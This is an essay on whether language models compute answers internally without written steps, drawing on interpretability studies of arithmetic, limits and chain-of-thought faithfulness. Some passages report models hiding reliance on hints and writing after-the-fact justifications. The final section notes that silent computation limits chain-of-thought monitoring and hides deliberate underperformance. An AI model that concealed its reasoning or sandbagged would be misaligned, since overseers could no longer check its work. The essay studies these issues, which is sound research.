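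All three rows would also fit a patched state that contains a complete description of the source numerator, such as "7, minus, 7, cosine, 2". The patch would then replace the question, and the model would correctly answer the new one by whatever method it normally uses. To rule this out, the experimenter has to remove the directions that encode the digits, then swap only the component of the hidden state that encodes the leading coefficient. The experimenter could find that component using problems with exponentials and logarithms, then swap it between problems with cosines and problems with exponentials.

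Removing the digits can greatly change the result of a swap test. In one of Shalev Merin's tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered two-step sums without writing the sub-answer. Swapping the component that seemed to hold the sub-answer changed the final answer in 28% to 35% of pairs. After Shalev Merin projected out the copied digit and the answer, the figure fell to 1% to 3%. The projection also removed about half or more of the component, so the low figures are weak evidence that the sub-answer was absent. Shalev Merin also swapped the complete hidden states of the five tokens after the sub-answer's equation and found almost no sign that the model carried the sub-answer separately.

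If the component swap gives 4/9, 25/9 and 28/9 across many coefficients, and a random component of the same size does not, that would be strong evidence that the model forms the leading coefficient and uses it. If the pattern appears only when whole states are swapped, the model may be carrying the symbols forward and combining them late. Even the first result would not show which method the model used. The second derivative at 0 is always twice the leading coefficient, so a network that used L'Hôpital's rule could pass the same test.

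The model must first answer all the unaltered questions correctly without written steps. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends repeating patching experiments with other measures, random seeds and sets of prompts.

### Patching a turning point

For curve sketching, an experimenter would naturally patch the x-coordinate of a turning point and check what height the model gives. The curve from the earlier worked example, (x² − 3)/(x − 2), would be a poor choice because every curve of the form (x² − k)/(x − p) has turning points whose height is twice their x-coordinate. A model that used this rule would turn a patched x-coordinate into the source curve's height, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether the patch had transferred an x-coordinate or a finished answer.

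Patching between two cubics can test whether a model finds the location of a minimum before computing its height. The curve y = x³ − 3x + 7 has its local minimum at x = 1, with height 5, and y = x³ − 27x + 60 has its local minimum at x = 3, with height 6. The experimenter asks for the height of the first curve's minimum and patches in the location from the second. If the model substitutes the patched 3 into the original formula, it should answer 27 − 9 + 7 = 25. An answer of 6 would mean that the patch had carried over the second curve's height. If the patch had carried over the coefficient 27 instead, the model would be working with x³ − 27x + 7 and should answer −47. An unchanged answer of 5 would mean that the model didn't use the patched state or that another part of the model compensated for the change.

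An answer of 25 would be particularly informative because 25 isn't the height of a turning point on either curve. It would be hard to explain unless the model stored a location separately from the formula and used it in a substitution. A failure to get 25 would be less informative because the test combines a curve whose minimum is at x = 1 with a state that places it at x = 3, a contradiction that never arises in normal use.

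### Turning 5 + 3 into 5 − 3

The closest published experiment concerns school arithmetic. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model, when it answers a word problem immediately, works out which operation it needs before carrying it out. They patched three open models, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using 3,600 short problems built from 1,200 templates, with numbers up to 50.

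In one test, the source problem used letters instead of numbers and called for x − y, while the target called for 5 + 3. The researchers patched the hidden state from the source's last position into the target, one layer at a time. In Llama-3 8B, the probability of 2, the answer to 5 − 3, began to rise with patches at layer 13 and peaked at layer 15, where 2 became more probable than 8. Patches from symbolic multiplication and division problems also changed the model's prediction on addition problems, and using unrelated templates for source and target made almost no difference.

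This design is convincing because the source problem used letters. It contained no 5, 3 or 2, so the patch couldn't have carried a finished answer or a copied number. The model must have combined subtraction from the source with numbers from the other problem.

Patches from a source problem, 5 + 3, into a target problem, 11 − 7, showed that the state held the operation before it held the numbers. At layer 14, the patch favoured 18, the result of adding the target's numbers, 11 + 7. The source's numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and by layer 18 the model gave the source's answer, 8. The two Qwen models went through the same stages at later layers.

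The study shows that a model can transfer a choice of operation, which is only part of what the limit experiment requires. Choosing subtraction resembles choosing to expand a series, but in the limit experiment the model also has to compute 2x² and use it in a further step. The study's problems were also very short. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the problems with two operations, so the researchers reported only the Qwen models' results on those problems. They give the effects of patching as probabilities, not as the share of answers that changed, so it is hard to say how reliably the transfer works.

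Their behavioural results suggest where a model might go wrong when solving a limit without visible steps. On GSM8K problems, letting four models write out their steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points on bare arithmetic, but only 6.7 on writing the correct symbolic formula. If calculus is similar, a model might silently identify the right leading terms and then make a mistake in the division. Patching could detect those correct terms even when the final answer is wrong, whereas scoring only the final answer would miss them.

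### Why closed models are out of reach

Probes, patches and attribution graphs all require access to hidden states, and patching also requires changing them during a run. Anyone with suitable hardware can do both with an open model such as Qwen or Llama. Companies run closed models such as GPT-6 Astra on their own servers and send customers the output, so outsiders have only behavioural evidence: which limits the model gets right, which mistakes it makes, and how filler tokens or changed numbers affect its answers.

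Developers don't have this problem with their own models. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also trained a replacement for the company's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI could run the 4/9 experiment on Astra in the same way. Outsiders can run it on open models, but a positive result there would not establish that Astra finds limits by the same method, because its architecture and training are undisclosed.

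## What has been found inside models that calculate

Anthropic's researchers can examine the internal workings of the company's closed models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model, on tasks ranging from two-digit sums to rhyming couplets. The units in these graphs are features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5".

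Most textbook limits end in arithmetic on small numbers, so addition is a sensible place to start.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=", two groups of features work in parallel. The first group handles approximate size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second group handles only last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two groups give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

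A rough estimate is enough, because the correct sum is the nearest number with the right last digit whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to 95 because it is closer to 95 than to 85, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85.

To label the features, the researchers recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for the last digits 6 and 9, in either order, should respond to 200 of these sums. It responds the same way to 6, 16 and 26, so its response repeats every ten numbers. This periodic representation is exact about the last digit but carries no information about size. The features for approximate size do carry that information, but they don't identify the last digit.

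When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation doesn't match the computation because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever internal changes make its predictions more accurate.

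### Do partial rules add up to an algorithm?

Each of these features is a partial rule. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, but that leaves nine possible answers below 100. Knowing that the sum is near 92 also leaves several possible answers.

One can reasonably call this combination of estimate and lookup an algorithm, because each part has a definite function and together they give the right sum whenever the estimate is close enough. The addition algorithm taught in school also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, the same table Claude has memorised, so using lookups doesn't disqualify a procedure.

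The opposing argument is that school addition works on numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for every column, whereas the rough pathway in Claude uses features tied to particular regions, such as "near 36" and "near 60". Other sums need other features, and training may not have produced one for every region. On this view, the model's features cover familiar numbers, and its accuracy could drop in regions they don't cover.

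I expect errors to help only a little in deciding between these views. A forgotten carry would give 85 instead of 95, but so would an estimate of 88. An answer of 105 would be more informative, because an estimate that is too high could produce it but a forgotten carry couldn't.

To add 36 and 59, the model forms an approximate sum and a last digit and uses both to reach 95, rather than simply recalling the answer. An experimenter who looked only for the carried 1, as a textbook would lead them to expect, might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the sum.

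The same could happen with limits. Suppose a model represents the limit of (e^(2x) − 1 − 2x)/(1 − cos 3x) as x approaches 0 as a fraction with denominator 9 and a value of roughly 0.45. Multiplying 9 by 0.45 gives about 4, so the model could answer 4/9 without forming the numerator's leading term, 2x². A search for that term inside the model would then fail even though the model had calculated the answer.

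### The same sum in other places

The feature for "6 and 9" is also active in texts without a plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. When a period starts at minute 6, the model predicts it will end at minute 45.

Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model adds the last digits. This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers could work out the new prediction beforehand.

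The citation example is also encouraging for limits, because the model evidently can apply stored arithmetic that the text only implies. Finding the limit of (1 − cos 6x)/x² as x approaches 0 similarly requires squaring 6 and halving the result, though the problem states neither step. The researchers leave for future work how the model recognises that addition is needed.

A sum may also be only an intermediate step. Claude completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 by default, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use 9 as an input. So in the graph, the model computes an intermediate result and uses it without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues call this suggestive of a general strategy. It is one example with very small numbers, and the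 evidence for it is weaker than for the citation.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a better-tested example of two-step computation, Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could find Texas first, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas and from there, together with "capital", to Austin. To test this route, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

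Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This answer is hard to explain unless it depends on an internal representation of the state. They also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so the answer didn't depend on one mechanism alone.

The first step of a limit may resemble the step from Dallas to Texas, because a model trained on many calculus texts can store the fact that the leading term of 1 − cos u is u²/2. But Dallas is always in Texas, whereas the leading term of k(1 − cos bx) changes with k and b, so the model has to calculate the coefficient as well as retrieve the form. The step from Texas to Austin is another retrieval, but the second step of a limit is a division.

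The answer to a curve-sketching problem is a list, so a model might also work out a later item before it writes the first. For example, it might find the height of a local minimum at the start and use it many tokens later. The same study found that Claude does something similar in verse, often planning the end of a line before writing the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, and Claude's next line ended in "rabbit". The final word changed only when the researchers altered those features at the line break. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and rhyming words are easier to plan than the results of a derivative.

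These examples are all successes, and the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They describe their findings as existence proofs for particular contexts. Some of the apparent confirmation is also automatic, because the way the researchers apply an intervention forces its effects on other features to match the graph up to the layer where the intervention ends. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as 1998 and "Sacramento".

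### Nine, then seven

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a more recent paper from Anthropic (July 2026), reports that a model formed one number and then another while writing about something else. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words.

The lens relies on derivatives. A small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final-layer hidden state at that position and at later ones. The researchers measured this effect on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results:

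J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

A hidden state is read by multiplying it by J_ℓ and then scoring the vocabulary in the usual way. The top-scoring words are those the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and scores the hidden state as if it came from the last layer, which works poorly in early layers.

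The Jacobian lens is not trained on the answers to a task, so it cannot learn to turn a coefficient a into a²/2 the way a probe might during its own training.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the hidden states in the middle of the word "crookedly". The top words in earlier layers included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of "crookedly", the text the model was about to write.

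Across many trials, the target of the silent task reached the top of the list a substantial fraction of the time when the model was told to think about it, and almost never without that instruction. The fraction tended to rise with model size.

Of these experiments, this one looks most like the limit problem, because 9 is an intermediate value that the question doesn't state, and it appeared before the result that depends on it. But the experiment doesn't show how much Claude can do in one forward pass. By the time Claude reached "crookedly", it had already copied several words, and each gave it another position to compute on, as a filler token would. Claude may have found 9 at one of these positions and only retrieved it later.

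The readout also doesn't prove that Claude used the 9 to get the 7. The researchers did show that the model uses such representations when it names something. They asked it to think of a sport, replaced the component for soccer with the one for rugby, and Claude reported rugby. In a larger test, similar swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's full representation of a concept in two. Swapping the part that the lens can read worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest, which makes up about 93% of the variance, worked in 5%. They also report that when they suppress what the lens reads, the model remains fluent but struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

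Anthropic's article *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which accompanies the paper, compares this readable part with the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control. More important for limit problems, the basic lens only finds concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. It could find "nine" but not "2x²" or "4/9", which take several tokens, so an experimenter would do better to choose a problem whose intermediate result is a whole number.

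### Combining steps in a tree

The calculations so far involve two or three operations. A model might not carry out the steps of a longer calculation in the order the question lists them. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), a news article about research by Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas, describes models that receive a row of digits such as 42135 and a series of instructions for shuffling them, and have to predict the final order.

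Probes and activation patching indicated that the models combined neighbouring instructions into larger ones, then combined those, as in a tree, instead of moving the digits one instruction at a time. This works because two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, which the model can compute without using the digits' positions at that point. As with long chains of lookups, this reduces the number of dependent steps, so eight instructions take three rounds instead of eight.

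As a shortcut, some models first computed whether the whole series amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five digits. They then combined the instructions in a tree. These models learned more slowly and did worse on long series. According to Li, a rule of thumb learned early in training becomes part of the model's mechanism, and the model then tends to generalise less well.

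The researchers used small models that they had fine-tuned on artificial data. Model size made little difference to the results, but that doesn't show that a general-purpose model tracks anything this way without such fine-tuning.

Nested limits allow the same trick. For (1 − cos(1 − cos 6x))/x⁴, whose limit at 0 is 162, a person would probably start from the inside and approximate 1 − cos 6x as 18x². But a solver can combine the two outer operations first. For small u, 1 − cos(1 − cos u) has the leading term u⁴/8, and substituting u = 6x gives 1,296x⁴/8, or 162x⁴. A model that took this route would never form 18x², so an experimenter who searched for 18 and didn't find it would have ruled out only one order of calculation.

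The trick works neatly for rearrangements of five digits because any two combine into another of the same 120, so the combined instruction never gets bigger. Leading terms combine as neatly only when they don't cancel. When they cancel, the solver needs more terms of each series, and the combined object grows.

### When the sub-answers appear

Two versions of a study of simple equations reached opposite conclusions. The study used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which the model must find B = 5 before A = 6. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers trained linear probes to read A and B from the hidden states at every position and layer. If a probe could read B before the written steps began, the model had apparently calculated it while processing the question.

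*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) reported that models solved one-step parts of a problem before writing anything and left longer calculations for the written steps. What appears to be the published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the models don't have the sub-answers before they start writing and compute them as they write.

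The table gives the best probe accuracy before the written steps for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Quantity | 2024 preprint (%) | 2026 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one step | 99.7 | 50.5 |
| A, which takes two steps | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| C, a sum that the answer doesn't need | 99.1 | 43.7 |

The other eight models changed in the same direction. Accuracy on B was between 86.5% and 100% in the preprint and between 28.9% and 67.4% in the later version.

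The most likely reason is that the researchers changed how they tested the probes. In the 2026 version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both the training and the test problems. In the preprint, the only stated restriction is that no whole problem occurs twice. Only 110 additions and subtractions of one-digit numbers have one-digit results, and the probes were trained on 10,000 problems, so a probe could easily have learned from the digits 2 and 3 that B was 5, whether or not the model had computed it.

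This changed the interpretation of row C. The high accuracy in the preprint suggested that the models calculated everything they could and then ignored what they didn't need, whereas the low accuracy in the later version suggests an efficient mechanism that skips unnecessary sums.

The later conclusion is more reliable. The stricter probes read B with 100% accuracy once Qwen2.5-7B was about to write it, so they can detect a sub-answer when it is present in a suitable form. The patching results also support the later conclusion. Replacing the hidden states at "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value Qwen2.5-7B later wrote for B, though it had a weak effect in some other models. Replacing the hidden states where the written steps repeat that equation did change the value.

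This doesn't prove that models can't calculate silently, because a model that is about to write out its steps has little need to finish them in advance. Kudo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B examples that went straight from the question to the answer. It then got 77.8% of the answers right, and the probes read B from the question with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 50.5% when written steps followed. So the model may do more of the calculation early when it doesn't write out the steps.

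No probe reached the researchers' 90% accuracy threshold in this silent test, and they suggest that a model that fails to solve a problem may not represent the sub-answer either. But that threshold is strict, because a probe that reads the value the model actually computed will be wrong whenever the model is, and the model was wrong 22% of the time. Comparing the probe's accuracy on problems the model got right with its accuracy on those it got wrong would be more informative.

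A result from Qwen2.5-7B without visible computation is therefore ambiguous. Shalev Merin's swap tests on two-step sums also showed little sign that the same model held a separate intermediate answer.

### The search for hidden steps in Huginn

Looped models seem better suited to hidden steps because they can apply the same layers again to an intermediate result. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for such steps in the looped model Huginn. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in order, 6 should become prominent in its hidden states during an early loop, and 7 should overtake it in a later one.

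The experimenters used the logit lens and the "coda lens" to convert hidden states into ranked lists of tokens. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's last two layers, which the model normally uses after its final loop.

Huginn answered about 19% of 2,000 questions correctly. The experimenters kept only the correct ones in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits, which left 67 problems. On average, both numbers rose quickly in rank over the first few loops. The final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result throughout, and the intermediate result never clearly led. For most problems, the two changed places around the sixth loop. This could mean that the model used the intermediate result to revise its answer, but the experimenters didn't investigate further.

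The tools also gave inconsistent results. Huginn repeats four layers in each loop. After the fourth layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same hidden states. After the first layer, the logit lens returned digits and the coda lens did not. A researcher who used only one lens at one layer could have concluded either that Huginn's hidden states were full of numbers or that they contained none.

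More loops didn't help Huginn much with the school word problems in GSM8K. Without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and it didn't improve further with up to 256. With written steps, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the experimenters checked the answer's format.

This negative result comes from a model that is weak at arithmetic. Huginn fails four out of five questions like (9 + 8) × 2, and it may have guessed many of the single-digit answers it got right, in which case there would be no steps to find. The experimenters don't rule out that Huginn computes in a form their lenses miss, and they suggest activation patching as a next step. I wouldn't infer anything from Huginn about a stronger looped model, including GPT-6 Astra if it loops.

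### Studies of longer written solutions

Two other studies from 2026 examine hidden states during mathematical reasoning, but they do so while the model writes its solution.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, had eight open models solve 3,800 problems, measured how strongly different parts of each network were active, and grouped the solutions by these measurements. Two language models, acting as judges, found a common solution method in 77% to 82% of the groups, compared with 6% to 11% of random collections from the same source. Asking for a different method usually moved a solution to another group, but rewording the problem usually didn't.

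If this holds for calculus, a limit solved by series might resemble an algebra problem solved by expanding brackets more than it resembles the same limit solved by L'Hôpital's rule. But different methods also produce different text, and the groups may partly reflect that text. The measurements cover only the written solution, not the question, so they can't show which method a model would use if it didn't write out its steps.

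In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how much a model's hidden states change from one written token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change most. In models trained to reason at length, correct solutions tended to show larger changes than incorrect ones. The difference was largest in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and small in history and law.

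The measure averages over the T − 1 transitions between T written tokens, so it can't be applied to a limit whose answer is a single token, which has no transitions. Even for long solutions, it indicates how much the hidden states change but not which quantity they encode.

### What carries over to a limit

The limit of 3(1 − cos 4x)/(2x²) as x approaches 0 is 12. A solver using the leading-term method recalls that the series for 1 − cos u starts with u²/2, substitutes u = 4x, multiplies by 3 to get 24x², and divides by 2x². The 24 doesn't appear in the question and isn't the answer, so it is an intermediate value like the nine in 3² − 2.

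Recalling the series for cosine seems well within what researchers have found inside models, since it takes the same kind of recall as linking Dallas to Texas. The arithmetic is also a reasonable extrapolation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku could pass the result of 4 + 5 to a multiplication and apply stored sums where the text only implied them. But getting to 24 takes a square, a halving and a multiplication, and nobody has shown that models chain these together as readily as one sum and one product. It would be surprising if every model formed 24 explicitly. Some might estimate the size of the answer separately from its last digit, as Haiku does with sums.

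Other findings apply less well to limits and curve sketching. The tree-like method for shuffles works only if combined moves stay simple, and the combined steps in many limits don't. Kudo and colleagues' main result concerns models that are about to write out their steps, so it doesn't show what the same models do when they must answer at once.

The largest gap is that none of these studies traced a model selecting which term to keep after others cancel. In the arithmetic examples, the question determines which operations are needed. For e^(2x) − 1 − 2x, the solver has to use ordinary arithmetic to find several series coefficients, then recognise which are zero and select the first that isn't. Curve sketching requires a similar selection when the solver rejects a zero of the derivative as a turning point, as at x = 0 on y = x³.

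## What a silent correct answer implies about written reasoning

If a model scores well on limit problems without writing out its reasoning, an experimenter can draw a conclusion from that score even without access to the model's internals. The argument has four steps.

1. The model gave correct answers without writing any working.
2. It had not stored those answers.
3. No shortcut gives the right answer across the whole test set.
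4. So the network computed the information that determines the answers while it processed the questions.

The first step requires evidence that the model was silent and a score that guessing can't explain. A single correct answer, such as 4/9, proves little. If 48 problems have 48 different answers, the model is very unlikely to get 40 right by luck.

The second step requires problems that the model is unlikely to have read. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they can make it unlikely that the model memorized the answers, but they can't rule it out.

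Shortcuts are harder to exclude, because an experimenter can only test for the ones someone has thought of. LatentMathBench, for example, allowed one that its developer noticed only after running the test. The third step therefore requires trap problems as well as ordinary ones, with a separate score for each group.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the network combined the 2 and the 3 from the question in some way to answer 4/9. It may not have formed the leading term 2x².

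### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent, because it also matters how the machine produces the behaviour. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. After each remark someone types, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one, and types its next line. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

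Another of his examples is a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant but are no evidence of the player's own ability.

One objection is that the conversation machine would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires that the machine be logically possible.

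In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) agrees with Block in principle. But he argues that very weak assumptions about what can physically exist rule out the machine, so a long, sensible conversation is still good statistical evidence against memorisation. A calculation that accompanies Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) estimates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. On conservative assumptions, speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, and each further bit doubles the number of conversations to store, so a machine that can hold M bits would last about log₂(M)/17 seconds. With a memory the size of the universe and one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^(−35) metres across, it would last 37 seconds. A sphere with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last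 less than six seconds.

This reply works much better for conversations than for limits. Specifying one of the 3.9 million limits in the earlier storage estimate takes only 22 bits, the same amount of information as 1.3 seconds of speech. The practical obstacle to memorising single limits is therefore exposure to them in training, not storage.

Block also describes a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with a bag of tricks, like the keyword rules of an early program that imitated a psychiatrist. A language model that passed a test on limits without much calculation might work more like this, storing the famous examples and applying a few rules to the rest. Rules take up little space, so Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude this possibility. Trap problems guard against it better than a larger number of ordinary problems.

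*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whether a network formed a leading term is a question about its internal process, regardless of who is right about intelligence, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of that process.

### What the conclusion leaves open

A network that computes limits silently may not do it the way a student would. In a simpler case, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. Block similarly imagines Martians who behave like people but process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

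Silent computation is not evidence of awareness either. A pocket calculator computes square roots internally, and nobody concludes that it is aware of them. Silent computation also does not imply that a model can describe its own method. Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it did addition.

The conclusion also applies only to problems like those in the test. Lample and Charton's integration model could often integrate two functions separately but not their sum, and Astra does far worse on KenKen puzzles than on competition mathematics.

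### Two routes from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a question can affect a model's answer, either directly or through the steps the model writes. A correct silent answer shows that the direct route works for that problem. When the same model writes out its steps, the answer may still come through the direct route, through the text, or through both.

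Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its hidden states and treat the text as a partial report. Writing out steps often improves accuracy, and Wang considers three explanations:

- The content of the text does the work.
- The hidden states do the work, and the text expresses only part of it.
- The extra computation helps, whatever form it takes.

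Wang favors the hidden states because written steps often omit something that influenced the answer, probes can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model finishes writing out its reasoning, and changing a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Filler tokens support the third explanation because they can help despite having no meaning.

To compare the explanations, Wang tested methods of each kind on three models at matched computing cost.

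| Task | Best kind of method | Lead over the next best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| Questions that require a written search plan | Written steps | 2.3 |
| Competition-style mathematics | Extra computation | 3.4 |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

Corrupting the text while preserving the relevant hidden state did 4.9 points less damage on the word problems than corrupting the hidden state while preserving the text, but 1.9 points more on the questions with a search plan.

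These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The leads are small, and hidden-state methods won clearly on only one of the four tasks. Wang partly accepts this and presents the view as a default working hypothesis that can fail on particular tasks. It is also unclear which kind of task limit problems resemble. A one-step limit may be like a school word problem, while a nested one may be closer to competition mathematics, where extra computation helped most.

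### What happens when someone changes a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps affect answers by corrupting them. The same method could be applied to the limit of (1 − cos 6x)/x² as x approaches 0. A model might write that 1 − cos 6x is about 18x² and correctly conclude that the limit is 18. The experimenter would change 18x² to 20x², delete everything after that step, and have the model continue. If the model then answered 20, the text affected the answer, but if it still answered 18, it ignored or corrected the error.

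Jia and Mu used only problems that a model had solved correctly in several written steps. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | School word problems (%) | Multiple-choice exam questions (%) | Hard reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

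Gemma's normal accuracy on these three kinds of task was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on tasks where it was normally less accurate. But Jia and Mu had also used different kinds of error, changing numbers and operations in the word problems and inserting false claims in words in the other tasks. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma and found that difficulty mattered for both kinds of error. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic and 3.9% on the word problems. False claims in words did so in 18.6% of cases on multi-step arithmetic and 6.5% on the word problems.

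The size of the effect is less certain. Two people checked a random sample and judged that Gemma had followed the error on 24% of the hard reasoning tasks, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% on the exam questions and none on the word problems, so the order of the task types stayed the same but the differences between them shrank.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a model trained to reason at length, followed errors much less often. Its text may still have been useful, because a model that checks its work can notice that 20x² is wrong and write a correction. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from written corrections, but the split depended heavily on how they instructed the model that labelled the replies.

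Even if the model ignores an error in its written reasoning, that doesn't show it could have answered silently. It can still use the correct steps before the error and write more steps after it. In the limit example, it could expand the cosine again and get 18 from the new text.

The results for the hardest tasks are strong evidence that written steps can determine an answer, but weaker evidence that the model needed those steps, since it might follow a false step even on a problem it could have solved without writing. Comparing a model's scores with and without written steps is a more direct test of whether it needs them. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, Phi-3 solved more than twice as many school word problems with written steps as without them, so on many of those problems it needed the text, or at least the extra computation that came with writing it.

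Jia and Mu tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters. How hard a problem is depends on the model, and Astra already answers nearly all school word problems without written steps. Astra would probably need written steps only for much harder problems, so it may be able to solve many textbook limits without them.

### Explanations that come after the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines chain-of-thought text as faithful if it identifies everything that was causally important for the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together. A model that can find 4/9 without writing any steps can also write a page about L'Hôpital's rule that fails this test.

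If the model writes "4/9" and then explains it, the explanation can't have caused the answer, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. The explanation may still describe what the network did, but it is a later justification. If the steps come first, they may have caused the answer, or the network may have reached 4/9 early and written steps that lead to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence of such "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. It also cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well.

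Experimenters often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a colleague got 5/9. They then check whether the model switches to 5/9 and whether its written reasoning mentions the note. Jia and Mu cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that when models trained to reason relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an objection that the text may just be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing. Similarly, a student who doesn't write down the check for 0/0 may still show steps that led to the answer. But if the reasoning presents 5/9 as the result of a calculation when it came from the hint, the omission is misleading.

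An unfaithful explanation can still give a calculus student a valid proof. If a model writes that the numerator is about 2x² and the denominator about 9x²/2, the student can check both claims and see that the limit is 4/9, however the network found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what the model will do on the next problem, or to know why it chose an action that is harder to check than a limit.

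### Less text for overseers to read

AI companies use written reasoning to look for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. The more a model can do silently, the less text there is to inspect. OpenAI says that when Astra works without a chain of thought, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions alone. A monitor can catch some misbehaviour this way, such as deleting a database, but it can't tell whether a model failed a test on purpose or because it couldn't do it.

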